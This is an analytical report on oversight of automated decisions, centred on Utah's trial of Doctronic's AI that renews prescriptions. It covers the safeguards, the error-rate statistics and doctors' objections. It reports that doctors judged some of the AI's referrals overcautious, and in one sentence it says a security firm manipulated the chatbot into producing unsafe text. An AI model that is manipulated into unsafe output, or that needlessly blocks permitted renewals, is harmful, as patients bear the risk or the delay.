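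Organisations can test how often reviewers catch errors by planting some, without waiting for an accident. Airports use software that inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of luggage and shows screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this as a way to keep overseers alert when real errors are rare. A bank could plant refusals it knows are wrong among those its staff review, provided that no real customer is affected. If staff caught 30 out of 100, the bank could estimate that they catch between about 20% and 40% of errors like these. It could use this estimate as the detection rate when calculating lasting errors, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

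The EDPS also suggests that, where time allows, overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Having two people review each decision can also help, if they work separately. Checking only a sample is cheaper, but the decisions have usually taken effect by the time of the check, and people outside the sample benefit only if the organisation traces the cause of the errors it finds.

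The AI Act does not explicitly require such measurements. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls their workload, their training and what happens to them when they disagree with the machine. The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but an overseer who meets these requirements and understands automation bias could still have only 30 seconds for each case.

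### Evidence before approval

Green would shift the burden of justification to the institution that wants to use an algorithm. A public agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. He does not want agencies to leave decisions to software alone or to be forbidden from using algorithms.

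Under this approach, the officials behind Robodebt, whose proposal did not mention averaging, would have faced a hard question. But an agency may be unable to show how well its staff oversee a system they have never used. A silent trial, like the one at the British hospitals, can measure the software's errors but not how people respond to its advice. To measure their response, the agency could run an experiment on old cases whose correct outcome it knows, including some where the software's recommendation is wrong. A regulator could also require people to check the software's early decisions before it is allowed to decide alone, as Utah has done with AI prescription renewals.

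## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a New York company, could renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some rules for companies that test AI under its supervision, and the state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against these renewals.

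In October, doctors still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The trial has therefore tested the AI's recommendations, but not yet what happens when it decides alone.

### How a patient gets a renewal

The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), took effect in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. It sets out these steps:

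1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside firm verifies her identity.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. Doctronic looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
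5. If a renewal fits medical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The contract lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and the AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

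The safeguards serve different tests.

| Safeguard | Test it serves | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of drugs | Anticipability | Covers vitamins but also drugs for irregular heartbeat |
| Doctors review all renewals for the first 250 patients before issue | Detectability | Doctors rely on what the AI asked |
| Doctors review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients after issue | Detectability | Patients may already be taking the drug |
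| Doctors then review 5–10% of renewals each month | Detectability | Nobody reviews the rest |
| Pharmacists see that AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor | Detectability and correctability | The pharmacist has to suspect a problem |
| Doctronic reports complaints and harm to the state | Detectability and correctability | Covers only harm the company learns of |
| Patients can sue | Correctability | The patient must connect the harm to the renewal |

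News reports describe the stages differently. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. This would be a much stricter test, because the contract sorts its drugs into nine classes.

Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. The contract lists these rates as benchmarks but, unlike the EU AI Act, doesn't require anyone to set a passing rate beforehand. Utah's officials will have to decide whether the rates are good enough after seeing them. They can end the trial at any time.

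The contract doesn't require insurance, but Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. Its terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, so a patient who renewed monthly would have paid $24 in six months and could have claimed at most $200. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for these renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

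### Harms that appear quickly and slowly

Patients notice the delay when the AI wrongly sends them to a doctor. A wrong renewal is more likely to go unnoticed, because the patient gets the drug she asked for.

How long the harm from a mistaken renewal goes unnoticed depends on the drug. Someone who takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and has recently started taking aspirin may notice unusual bruising within days. Someone with failing kidneys may feel well on the diabetes drug metformin until a blood test reveals the problem. Long-term use of the steroid prednisone can weaken bones for years before one breaks. Stopping the drug prevents further harm but can't undo damage such as a bleed in the brain.

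The state's memorandum shows that officials can predict many of these errors. Surescripts records which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but it does not reliably include test results, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The AI is therefore most likely to make a mistake when the patient's health or treatment has changed since the last prescription and the patient doesn't mention it.

The drug list only partly deals with this. According to the memorandum, the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes metformin, and the memorandum says that kidney tests are relevant for patients who take it.

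### What the 99.2% agreement rate measured

Before the trial, Doctronic told Utah that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. The figure came from a study whose authors included the company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced them that the AI could safely renew prescriptions.

The study covered 500 urgent-care consultations by video or telephone, and no renewals. Urgent-care doctors have to diagnose a new complaint. In a renewal, the diagnosis is usually known, and the difficulty is noticing that an old treatment no longer suits the patient.

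Even for urgent care, the figure is hard to interpret. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases and differed in about 95, yet the treatment plans differed in only 4. In at least 91 cases, then, the plans counted as matching although the diagnoses did not. Different illnesses can share a treatment, so matching plans are weak evidence that the AI had understood what was wrong.

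### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the judging, though the state has since started an independent review. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
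| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second did not | 43 |
| – both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| – doctor thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The state also reported a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

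A doctor's request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal was wrong. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirming laboratory results as an example of what the doctors wanted. But if the AI had decided alone, all 65 questioned renewals would have gone to a pharmacy without that information.

Agreement between the doctors and the AI can also hide errors, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor might not know about it either. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were better placed to notice wrong scores, since they had heard the caller's account themselves.

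About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It added that Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between the AI and doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Three months is long enough for some bleeding or allergic reactions to appear, but not for most harms that develop slowly.

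### What 250 cases without an error would prove

Suppose the doctors had found no wrong renewals at all in the first 250 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* unrelated cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *n* = 250, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. A review that found no errors would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, unless the sample is very small.

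| Cases reviewed without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. The last row covers the contract's first two stages, so the stronger evidence is available only after 1,000 patients have received renewals that no doctor checked beforehand.

The limit for renewals alone would be higher. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the AI recommended 72% for renewal, as in the first results, doctors would have reviewed only 180 renewals. The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every wrong renewal. If they recognise only half, 250 cases with no errors found rule out only error rates above 2.4%.

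An average error rate for the whole list could also hide a high error rate for one drug. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, many drugs would have only one or two patients, or none. Five renewals of a heart drug without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. To find out whether the AI handled blood thinners safely, a state would have to review a few hundred renewals of them.

The monthly samples would be a weak check on rare faults. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals a month and one fault made 10 of them wrong, a random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample about 65%. By the time a doctor reviewed a wrong renewal, the patient might have finished a 30-day supply. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs and a smaller share of the rest would find serious errors sooner for the same amount of work.

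A clean record is also weaker evidence about the AI once the company changes it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found it overcautious. That would help patients the AI had sent to a doctor needlessly, but some of the newly approved renewals might be wrong. Mello warned of such "scope creep" in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on how companies can change a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

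### Doctors' objections and the state's changes

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was concerned about renewals that the AI would eventually issue alone.

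Other doctors shared that concern. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, pointed out in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient asking for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the trial was a doctor, and that some experts thought Doctronic's AI needed oversight from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA had said in January that the matter was outside its remit.

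According to MedCity News (2026), the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into producing unsafe text, but Pavelle replied that such text cannot authorise a prescription. The state's review found that the trial's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and blocked controlled drugs. However, a patient who wants a renewal can deny having side effects without hacking anything, just as she could lie to a doctor.

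The May memorandum proposed several changes:

- Remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs from the list.
- Ask patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel about bleeding, planned operations and new medicines before each renewal, and send anyone who answers yes to a doctor.
- Require those patients to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
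- Require a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, within 30 days of the first renewal.

These rules would catch foreseeable errors before they caused harm, but they apply only to particular drugs. The memorandum proposed no special checks for ticagrelor, which reduces clotting much as clopidogrel does, or for other diuretics such as furosemide, though the contract's list includes them.

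The memorandum also discusses a rule that would have let the AI renew a prescription only if Doctronic had the patient's medical records or the patient had a free video appointment. Officials preferred to encourage both without requiring either. The rule would have shut out some of the people the trial was meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

By November, the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It had also set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

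### The harm from missed renewals

Supporters argue that the current system harms patients too. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of this failure to difficulty in getting the medicine, which would be about 37,500 deaths. But his figure includes patients who can't afford their drugs, and a quicker renewal does little for them. The state said in its status update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

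The human check is also often brief. The memorandum describes clinics where a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little attention to recent test results, though it notes that good national data are lacking. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval if the patient's prescription is on file. Oskowitz claimed in January that the AI makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing published since supports the second claim.

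The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with pharmacists has limits. A pharmacist meets the patient and may know her. A pharmacist can also measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which the AI cannot do (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026). The memorandum also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the trial covers.

An invented example shows how faster renewals could outweigh extra mistakes. Suppose 10,000 patients need a renewal. Under the ordinary system, 300 run out of pills, and doctors wrongly renew 1% of the other 9,700 prescriptions, or 97. With the AI, only 50 run out, but it wrongly renews 1.2% of the other 9,950, or about 119. The AI prevents 250 gaps in treatment but makes about 22 more wrong renewals. It does less harm overall unless a wrong renewal is more than about 11 times as harmful as a gap.

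Nobody has published the actual error rates of AI and ordinary renewals. Utah's results compare the AI's recommendations with doctors' opinions of them, and do not show how often ordinary renewals are wrong. Independent doctors could measure both rates by reviewing a mixture of AI and ordinary renewals, with full medical records and without knowing which were which. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah signed agreements in October to test AI with two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, using outside evaluators. The hospital groups' patient records could make such a comparison possible.

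### Further trials in Utah

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more companies' trials, which Utah approved on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does, but will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Both companies need written approval from the state before they reduce human review.

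The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can start a treatment. It examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe any of eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

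Finding no errors in 100 prescriptions would rule out only error rates above about 3%, a weaker guarantee than finding none in 250. But the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually fade when they stop using the cream. A smaller sample is therefore easier to justify for acne creams than for blood thinners, although the AI could still mistake another skin condition for acne and delay the right treatment.
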